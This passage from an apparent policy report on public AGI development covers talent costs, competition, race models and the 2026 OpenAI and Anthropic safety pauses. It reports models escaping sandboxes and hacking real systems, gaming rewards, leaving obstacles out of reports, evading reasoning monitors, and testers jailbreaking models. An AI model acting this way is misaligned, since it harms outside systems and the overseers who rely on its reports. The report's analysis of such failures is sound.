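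Only about 8 of the 34 points are for cases in which a single government laboratory finishes developing AGI. Four participants said that such laboratories were too far behind in computing and especially in talent. One suggested overcoming this by banning private AGI research and then hiring the people who had worked on it. A consortium seemed more likely, partly because the government would not have to choose a single developer.

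The historical data gave a higher estimate, 59 percent, when all five categories had equal weight. The government had led 78 percent of the very large projects on the list but only 23 percent of important AI developments. Participants raised their estimates somewhat after seeing these figures, but their first answers still closely predicted their final ones. Eleven people can't settle this question, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney stress the uncertainty. They held the workshop before the events of 2026 made government involvement easier to imagine. The ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers, since participants mostly agreed on it even when their overall estimates differed.

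### Removing the pay gap by removing the other offers

A researcher will usually take a job if

salary ≥ best other offer − value of doing this work instead.

A public developer can try to raise salaries or make the work more attractive. A single national project can also reduce what researchers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a researcher could earn $1.5 million a year at OpenAI and would give up $200,000 of that to work for the public. The project would have to pay $1.3 million. If the government closed or absorbed the private AGI developers, and the researcher's next best offer was $400,000 from a company doing something else, the project would have to pay only $200,000, which is almost exactly the American civil service cap.

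The yearly pay bill for 3,000 staff would fall from $3.9 billion to $600 million. The saving is small next to the cost of computing, but it would matter politically, because governments find high public salaries harder to defend than large budgets. Researchers would earn less because they had lost their bargaining power, and some would be left with worthless shares.

The gap would not close completely, because investment firms, chip designers and foreign laboratories would still want the same people. If the government took over companies instead of closing them, the Constitution would require it to pay their owners a fair price. Investors recently valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion, about 30 times the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money. Claiming the computing would be cheaper, but companies that could no longer sell frontier models would have less revenue to build data centres,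 and the project would need public money to make up the shortfall.

### What could go wrong

Critics expect a developer without competitors to become slow. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that competition ordinarily brings faster progress and better value for consumers. The Manhattan Project created some of this pressure internally. It pursued several ways of producing bomb material at once, and when one bomb design failed in 1944, Los Alamos reorganised around another within weeks. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos. An AGI project could likewise keep two or three teams with separate computing. But fear of Germany also drove the wartime scientists, and internal rivalry would probably be weaker without an outside threat. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp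 Speed for AI* argues for a different precedent, the 2020 vaccine programme, in which the government paid several companies and let them compete.

Researchers might also refuse to join. Workshop participants thought that employees could resign in protest at nationalisation, or move to a foreign competitor if the government forced their company to work for it. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, after it became clear that Germany would not have a bomb, but that was during a world war. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. They could make that threat because Microsoft had offered them jobs. A single project would remove such offers at home, which would keep some people in their posts and push others abroad.

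Security rules would drive away more researchers. Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, in a field where many of the best people are foreign citizens. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American security clearance in 1950. He went to China five years later and led its missile programme. America had earlier gained from emigration, since Fermi and many other leading figures at Los Alamos had fled fascist Europe. The usual reply is that a project needs only a few hundred core researchers, and that frontier computing and a sense of emergency could persuade that many to join. That may be true for the first year or two, but the postwar exodus from Los Alamos suggests that the emergency would have to continue for them to stay.

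Foreign developers pose a harder problem, because American law can't shut them down. The Soviet Union needed four years to catch up even with stolen designs, largely because it had to build an entire nuclear industry, whereas China already has an AI industry. Export controls could hold Chinese companies back, and Aschenbrenner suggests bringing in Britain, Japan and South Korea to widen the lead. He would also offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects. China would have little reason to accept while it thought it could catch up.

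Open-weight models also limit any monopoly, since the best are only about four months behind the frontier. A government could weaken this competition somewhat by forbidding American companies to release new ones, since existing models become dated quickly. But that would leave the market to foreign releases, and American engineers who did not want to join the project could keep improving those models at companies with modest computing power.

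The more successful a public AGI project was, the stronger the objection that it concentrates power would become. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues, while calling this speculative, that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military power and prevent anyone else from building it. Aschenbrenner replies that private development would give the same power to chief executives, and that courts, elections and military tradition have restrained governments for centuries. But those restraints were weak during the Manhattan Project, which he takes as his model. Harry Truman, for example, learned the details of the atomic bomb only after he became president. Aschenbrenner therefore wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a technical board with legal power to block new training runs.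 Its members would need better protection from removal than board members of the Tennessee Valley Authority, whom presidents have repeatedly removed.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a national project with a lightly regulated private industry. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. They expect a national project to reduce misuse by terrorists and others but raise the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime. These ratings are their own judgement. Instead of either approach, they want governments to build the means for an international halt.

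### Bostrom's alternative

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, proposes "open global investment", which would leave AGI to companies but let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would regulate safety, while laws, treaties and perhaps data centres in several countries would make the companies hard to confiscate. In a preface to the version on the forum LessWrong, he says that he does not hold the proposal with great conviction and that it is close to the present situation.

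He makes three main arguments for it. Property rights and company law already exist, so governments would not have to invent and test a new institution while AI was advancing quickly. Powerful people with shares would have a reason to oppose a seizure of the companies, and foreign rivals with shares might race or sabotage a little less. Finally, investors would supply the capital instead of legislatures.

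Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer to the rest of the world. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and nobody else had any part in it, the coefficient would be

1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of shares worldwide. The difference is real but small, and the calculation assumes that shares in AGI companies would be distributed like other shares, but founders and early investors hold large parts of these companies. Bostrom's example also gives some shares a thousand times as many votes as others, so control could be much more concentrated than profit.

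The model appeals to a developer trying to keep up because it keeps market salaries, fast purchasing and private capital. But it does not necessarily preserve competition. In one version, the government backs a single company by restricting other developers' access to chips, waiving antitrust law so the company can buy its rivals, or refusing to license anyone else. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several, but he observes that governments would have roughly the same means of suppressing competitors whether the chosen developer was public or private.

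### Being better and being alone

A developer can lead because its people, machines and methods are better than everyone else's, or because someone has kept rivals out. In both cases it is zero months behind the frontier, so measuring only the lag can hide slow progress.

Suppose the American frontier would have risen by 15 points a year on the Epoch index, but the government shuts down every private developer and its own project gains only 8 points a year. After two years, the project is still the most capable American developer, but it is 14 points below where American AI would have been. If a foreign developer starts 7 points behind the project and gains 12 points a year, it closes the gap by 4 points a year and overtakes the project after 21 months, even though the project has no domestic rivals.

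Bell Labs led at some times because it was better than its rivals and at others because they were kept out. It invented the transistor before other capable groups, including one at Purdue University that was working on the same materials. A protected market helped it keep its position in telephone equipment, but younger companies overtook it within about a decade in chips, where it had no such protection. The Manhattan Project was better than the German effort, which never built a working reactor, but it faced no private competitor at home.

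A charter could provide the legal basis for keeping rivals out. When Congress created Comsat, a private satellite company, in 1962, it made Comsat the only American participant in what became Intelsat, the international satellite network. But the Soviet Union built a competing network, and in 1984 President Reagan decided to allow private American competitors. An AGI charter could similarly reserve frontier training for one developer if Congress backed it with a licensing law and control over chips. The framework for a National AI Charter Act could become such a law if Congress approved only one large company.

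A charter can permit high salaries, quick purchases and long-term borrowing, which would give a good team a fair chance against private companies, but it can't itself make a developer better. If Congress also granted exclusivity, the developer could stay first in the United States even if it used those freedoms poorly, and its weakness would first become apparent in comparison with foreign competitors.

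## What slowing down for safety cost OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

A public or chartered developer would probably have legal safety duties, and these could make it fall behind the frontier even if its pay, purchasing and capital were adequate. A safety constraint is a rule that makes a developer delay, limit or give up training or release until it meets a safety condition. The best evidence on how far such constraints set a developer back comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both slowed parts of their work in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. By late November neither had visibly lost its position. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and the two companies slowed down at about the same time, so neither found out how far it would fall behind if it stopped alone.

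### The arithmetic of delay

Stopping training costs a developer much more than holding back a finished model. Suppose a developer is level with the frontier, which rises by about 15 points a year on the Epoch index. If it halts all training for six months while its rivals carry on, it falls behind by

15 × 0.5 = 7.5 points.

A developer that stops training for six months falls six months behind, and it stays there unless it later improves faster than everyone else. If it keeps training but releases nothing for six months, its best internal model is still at the frontier. Its customers end up using a product 7.5 points behind the frontier, so some may leave, but the developer can offer them its newer model when the delay ends.

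Open-weight models make both delays more damaging. The best of them are about four months, or 5 points, behind the frontier. Four months into a training halt, anyone can download a model as good as the developer's best, and after six months the developer is 2.5 points behind the best open-weight models. A developer that delays only its releases loses ground in the same way with the models it sells, but not with those it uses internally. This would soon hurt a private company, because customers help pay for its next training run. It would hurt a public developer funded by a legislature less, so public money could make such delays easier to sustain.

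Some safety constraints have no end date. A developer whose model refuses to help with advanced hacking loses some customers but no capability. Compulsory monitoring, however, uses computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the inference it covers. Inference means running a model, which developers do during training and testing as well as for customers. If that increase applied to all of a developer's computing, a fixed budget would do 1/1.2, or 83 percent, as much work. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows four to five times a year, so the developer would be about a month and a half behind in compute. That lag would stay constant, whereas the delays from repeated training halts add up.

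### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then gradually let the work resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In RL, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer.

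Meanwhile, OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier laboratory had previously committed to slowing a model because of its cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI had restarted the large RL run on 28 August.

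OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than two months after its previous major release, GPT-5.6. It trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Engadget speculated in *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* that Astra might be the company's last major model for a while.

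OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not published a total. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work had continued throughout. Experts told the magazine that investigating the Hugging Face attack had probably taken $4 million to $15 million of computing, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI presumably lost more by having engineers rebuild the research systems instead of improving models.

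On 20 September another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI again paused RL and internal use of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company now bars internet access during this training. That could make its models somewhat worse at using the web, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of the effect.

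OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did badly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks a private company should not be the one to make it.

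OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, so its customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

The delay may have been short partly because OpenAI did not require the new models to be much safer than GPT-6 Astra. According to the company's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A law requiring each model to be safer than the last on such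 measures might have kept GPT-6.2 Astra off the market for much longer.

### Anthropic's freezes

Anthropic had started slowing down before the summer. In February its staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, for example by writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. They discarded three days of reinforcement learning (RL) and restarted from an earlier copy. In April the company froze all changes to its RL environments for roughly a month. These environments are the tasks and scoring rules on which models practise, and staff had been producing them faster than they could check them. During the freeze they flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat.

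In the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. All this comes from *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August after disclosing that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests.

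Anthropic responded to those break-ins by pausing its higher-risk RL environments and outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. It told Axios that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and better isolate its test systems (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting manual review.

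The table shows how far each pause would have set a developer back if all its progress had stopped, assuming it normally gains 15 points a year. The true losses were probably smaller because other work continued, although a team that has to rebuild its systems can lose time after a pause ends.

| Developer | What it stopped | How long | Index points, if all progress had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
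| OpenAI | RL on its latest models | Two weeks | 0.6 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | At most about six and a half weeks, to 28 August | 1.9 |
| OpenAI | RL and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | 0.5 |
| Anthropic | RL on Mythos Preview, partly discarded | Three days | 0.1 |
| Anthropic | Changes to RL environments | About a month | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some | 1.7, if six weeks |

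OpenAI's two-week pause overlapped with the hold on its largest run, so its pauses set it back by at most 2.4 points in total, or a little under two months, which is half the lag of the best open-weight models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, one day after describing its pauses, and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, against 53 for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 was available by mid-November. These releases are weak evidence that the August pause did not set Anthropic back, because Anthropic had probably done most of the training for the first two before the pause began. Lost training time would affect models released months later.

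Anthropic has since delayed one recent model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that it did so to strengthen security, and that the company says it may hold back releases even at a commercial cost. Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the delay. This delay could matter more than the others because every later stage of a model's development depends on pretraining.

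### Rivals, customers and researchers

The two companies mostly competed with each other, and neither pulled clearly ahead. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's September pause. In November OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at a twentieth of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI chose both the test and the price comparison, so they don't prove that it had regained the lead.

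Makers of open-weight models did not catch up either. In a September report, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, put them just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Mozilla thought the gap had been narrowing, but its report came too early to measure the effect of the summer pauses. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic were "definitely vulnerable" to cheaper competitors despite their many users.

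Neither company has published how many customers it lost because of a delay. The delays do not seem to have deterred investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. In late September, Bloomberg had reported a target of about $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI has since postponed its stock market listing until next year. The pauses could have contributed to the lower valuation and the postponement, but so could many other things.

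There is no sign that researchers left because their employer had become too slow. Several people who worked on safety or ethics at OpenAI had recently left when it announced its first pause, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Slowing down can't have caused most of those departures, and it might have prevented some. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control of it was widening fast. Some of the employees wanted their companies to stop training new models altogether.

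According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories permanently. Neither company has adopted the idea. It would let them keep their capability and use it for their own research, but they would have to fund it by selling weaker models in competition with free ones that kept improving.

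None of this evidence shows what a developer would lose by slowing down alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the same summer, for similar reasons, and each relieved some of the pressure on the other. Fortune (2026) noted that both had traced part of the problem to their RL environments and built similar monitoring tools. If OpenAI alone had stopped for six months, Anthropic would have had that time to win OpenAI's customers and recruit its staff.

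Both companies also chose when to pause and when to resume. They could end a pause as soon as it set them back too far, so their pauses were bound to look manageable. A developer under a legal safety duty could not do that. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued after the August announcement that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whatever that turns out to be. By November OpenAI had made some of its new checks routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these checks slow its releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had earlier proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier RL run before continuing it.

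### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

Anthropic had already decided not to accept an open-ended delay while its rivals continued. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

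Anthropic argued that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped to build safeguards and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The one that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic's policy had always allowed it to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, and by 2026 it could fairly say that they had not. A lone pause of a year would leave a developer 15 points behind the frontier and 10 points behind the best free model, which supports Anthropic's concern about falling behind.

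Critics replied that Anthropic had removed the promise just as it was starting to matter. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Time magazine that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. If a company promises to pause only when it is far enough ahead, it also judges for itself whether it is. In a close race no company is, so the promise lapses when competition puts the most pressure on safety. A promise to stop even if rivals continue may also be worth making because keeping it would hurt the developer, which shows governments and rivals that the developer takes its own warnings seriously.

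OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the summer of 2026 without a promise that forced them to, which suggests that a company can stop without a binding pledge. Anthropic disclosed its pause two weeks after OpenAI announced its own, so one developer's caution may make another's easier, though both also had their own break-ins to deal with. But the pauses were partial and lasted only weeks, far short of what the old promise could have required. Anthropic now wants a lawful, verifiable mechanism for slowing the whole field, which would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone.

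### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put this problem into mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Team i has a capability cᵢ, drawn at random from between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of caution sᵢ between 0 and 1. Its score is

cᵢ − sᵢ

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability sᵢ and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. The number e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

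If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice, given that the others reason the same way, is

s = c / (1 + e(n − 1))

up to the maximum of 1. Take a winner with a capability of 1 and full enmity. Against one rival it chooses a caution of 0.5, and against four rivals only 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. More rivals and more enmity generally make the race more dangerous, especially when μ is small, because teams of similar skill can win by taking risks. Knowing more about one another's capabilities can also make the teams less careful.

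Now suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. If the leader is ahead by Δ, it chooses

s = Δ / e

again up to 1. If it were any more careful, the other team would cut its own caution far enough to win, and would prefer that to losing. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader wins with a caution of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. In this version a developer can afford only as much caution as its lead will pay for, which is close to Anthropic's reasoning about when it would pause.

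Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not include a legal minimum, but it is easy to add one. Let a law require the leader to take a caution of at least L and leave its rival free. The rival can win with a caution just below L − Δ. It will do so if it values that more than the leader's success, that is, if

L − Δ > (1 − e)L, or Δ < eL.

So the law-bound developer keeps first place only if its lead is at least eL, enmity times L. If enmity is still 0.5 and L is 0.8, it needs a lead of 0.4, so a lead of 0.2 is too small.

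The rival has to reduce its caution only to just under 0.6, because the law prevents the leader from cutting corners in return. The chance of disaster therefore falls from 60 to about 40 percent, even though the careful developer loses. But this depends on there being only one rival not bound by the law. If a third developer is as capable as the second, the two undercut each other until neither takes any caution. A law that applied the same minimum to everyone would work much better. With L at 0.8 for both of the original teams, the leader could take almost full caution and still win. An American law could do that for American companies but not for Chinese ones, so the case with several unbound rivals of similar ability is probably more realistic.

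The race model assumes a single race with one winner, but OpenAI and Anthropic release new models every few weeks and can react to each other. It also treats caution only as a disadvantage. Anthropic's freeze removed faulty environments that rewarded cheating, and an AI model that learns to cheat at a task may not learn to do the task. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with such faults, it broke out of its simulated test system and attacked other simulated systems to get high scores. Fixing the environments therefore probably prevented some expensive accidents and may also have improved the models.

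For a public developer, the sign of Δ matters most, because it shows whether the developer starts ahead or behind. A chartered company formed from OpenAI or Anthropic might start with a small lead, and could lose first place if a strict duty applied only to it. A new public laboratory would almost certainly start behind. In the two-team version of the model, it would lose with or without a safety law, because the leader could match any reduction in the laboratory's caution.

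## Whether a safe developer behind the frontier protects anyone

Suppose a public developer has a perfectly safe model, one that never deceives its users, breaks out of its tests or helps criminals. The developer is six months behind three careless private rivals. Each rival has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster in the next few years, independently of the others, so the chance that at least one of them does is

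1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent.

Without the public developer, the chance would also be 27 percent. The 10 percent is invented, but any other figure would lead to the same conclusion. If the public developer does nothing except build its own model carefully, it does not change the total risk, whether it is one month or two years behind.

The number of rivals matters, and so does how the developer was created. If the government took over one of three careless companies and made it safe, the total risk would fall from 27 percent to 19 percent. Taking over one of ten would lower it only from 65 percent to 61 percent. With ten rivals, making all of them somewhat safer could reduce the risk more than taking one over. If the public developer's work cut each rival's risk by a fifth, to 8 percent, the total would fall to 57 percent with ten rivals and 22 percent with three.

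Customers who chose the safe model would avoid some everyday harms, such as bad medical advice. But a rival can cause a disaster with a model it has not sold to anyone. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

A safe model six months behind the frontier would not keep dangerous skills from criminals either. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again. If the public developer's model refused to help a criminal, the criminal could download one of these instead.

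### The case that it changes nothing

The sceptic's case has three premises:

1. The gravest harm comes from the most capable AI systems.
2. A developer behind the frontier does not build those systems.
3. Its restraint binds only itself.

The sceptic concludes that such a developer changes nothing that matters.

One objection is that weaker systems may do more damage in total, because anyone can run them and no company can cut off a user. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, helped British and American testers develop attack code without refusing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. It is unclear which models the attackers used.

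This objection does not help the public developer much, since the developer's restraint would not have prevented those attacks. The danger of losing control of a system also seems to grow with capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* says that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other organisations rely on. The Next Web reported in September that Astra carried them out in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

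Almost by definition, a trailing developer does not build the most capable systems, but it can partly make up for an older model by running it for longer. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that AI agents could solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. But private companies can do the same, and they have more processors.

A constant lag also matters more as progress speeds up. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every T months, a frontier model can handle tasks longer than those of a model L months behind by a factor of

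2^(L/T).

In April 2026 two British ministers cited the institute's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, down from every eight (Kendall and Jarvis 2026, *AI cyber threats*). At those rates, frontier models go from being 1.7 times as capable as the models of a developer six months behind to 2.8 times as capable, even though the developer is still only six months behind.

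The premise about restraint is easier to dispute, because developers copy one another. OpenAI and Google had policies similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy within about a year of its publication. If a public developer showed that a model could be both safe and useful, its rivals would lose an excuse for not doing the same, and a legislature could require them to. But Anthropic was close to the frontier when the others followed it. Rivals could dismiss a trailing developer's example by saying that its model was safe only because it was weak, and they might be right.

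Even if all three premises are true, the sceptic's conclusion does not follow. The premises cover only what the developer builds and what it refrains from building, but it might protect people in other ways, such as by responding to dangers that others create.

### How much lag each kind of protection tolerates

The figures below are rough judgements, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

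| Kind of protection | Lag it tolerates | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to build or release dangerous systems | None | Whether a rival already has them |
| Checking other developers' agents as they act | Little or none | How well an agent can fool a weaker checker |
| Finding software flaws before attackers do | About two to five months | When open-weight models catch up, and how long repairs take |
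| Developing safety methods for others | A few months to several years | Whether the problem appears in weaker models |
| Advising lawmakers | About a year | How quickly training methods change |
| Supplying public services | A year or more | How hard the work is |
| Testing other developers' models | Any, even with no model | Whether those developers give access |

Finding flaws is the clearest case in which a few months matter. A model that finds weaknesses for an attacker can find them for the owner of the software too, and the owner can repair them. The AI Security Institute describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders. For a defender that relies on its own model,

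time to spare = open-weight lag − defender's lag − time needed for repairs.

If open-weight models are five months behind the frontier and repairs take two months, a defender one month behind has two months to spare, but one six months behind finishes three months late. The institute measured an open-weight lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the margin has been shrinking. It may have grown again after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview brought a jump in hacking ability in April 2026. In July, a joint test by the institute and CAISI, the American testing centre, found Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models (CAISI, 2026).

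A model behind the frontier is still of some use to defenders. Defenders can read their own source code, which attackers often cannot, and older or cheaper models let them search more of it. On tasks that both models solved reliably, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so the same money would pay for about 45 times as many attempts. That would help against the many attackers who also use models behind the frontier, but it would do little against someone with a frontier model or a frontier model that attacked on its own.

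Britain has already tried this kind of defence. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities by October 2026. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so the models were presumably foreign. The government could evidently get better tools from private companies than it could have built itself, as long as those companies were free to supply them.

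Foreign users cannot always get access to frontier models. In June 2026 the United States temporarily barred them from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A government ministry abroad that had built a service on either model would have needed a replacement at once, and a year-old public model would have been far better than nothing. Even without the ban, such a model might have been good enough for translating documents or searching records, as users of Apertus have found. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, planned to argue in October that the country should develop more technology itself, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

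A ministry could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no foreign government could switch it off. A public developer would therefore mainly add openness about how the model was trained. That openness would be a real benefit, like the free access to the genome that the Human Genome Project provided, but it would not reduce the risk from the careless rivals.

### Safety methods that others can use

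Research on small models sometimes applies to large ones. In October 2025 the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden weakness in a language model, and that the number did not rise noticeably with model size. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, no more than a model Meta had released in early 2023. A public developer more than two years behind could have run this experiment, and the result matters to every developer that trains on text from the web.

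Testing tools can spread even further. The institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing AI models, and METR moved its own tests to Inspect in January 2026. The institute also funds other people's research through the Alignment Project, and neither effort required it to train a frontier model. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the fund in July 2025, with more than £15 million and partners including Anthropic and Amazon. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and its first 60 projects had been chosen.

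Other safety problems appear only in capable systems. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating by models in all of its tests of hacking ability. Researchers cannot learn how to stop clever cheating by studying a model too weak to do it, so even six months behind the frontier could be too far for this kind of work.

At the end of November, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The perfectly safe model in the thought experiment is therefore a generous assumption, since no developer knows how to build one at the frontier. A method that did work on stronger systems would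 be worth more than almost anything else a public developer could produce.

Careless rivals would still have to use a safe developer's method for it to protect people from their systems. They probably would if it were cheap or made their products better, but they would adopt an expensive method only if the law required it.

### The UK institute: testing without a model

The UK institute has no frontier model, so its record shows how much a public body can do without one. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express, the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Its staff got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They sent another system thousands of automated prompts and got it to explain how to make a biological weapon.

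Companies have fixed some of these faults. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that government testers' findings helped it strengthen its defences against misuse. OpenAI wrote that within one business day it fixed flaws the American centre had found. Both companies had an interest in describing the work as a success, but CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* also reports that the testers found previously unknown weaknesses. This is the best evidence that a public body can make its rivals' models somewhat safer, and in the thought experiment doing so did more good than owning a safe model.

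The institute had Mythos Preview attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The institute thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. The model completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would have been a harder target.

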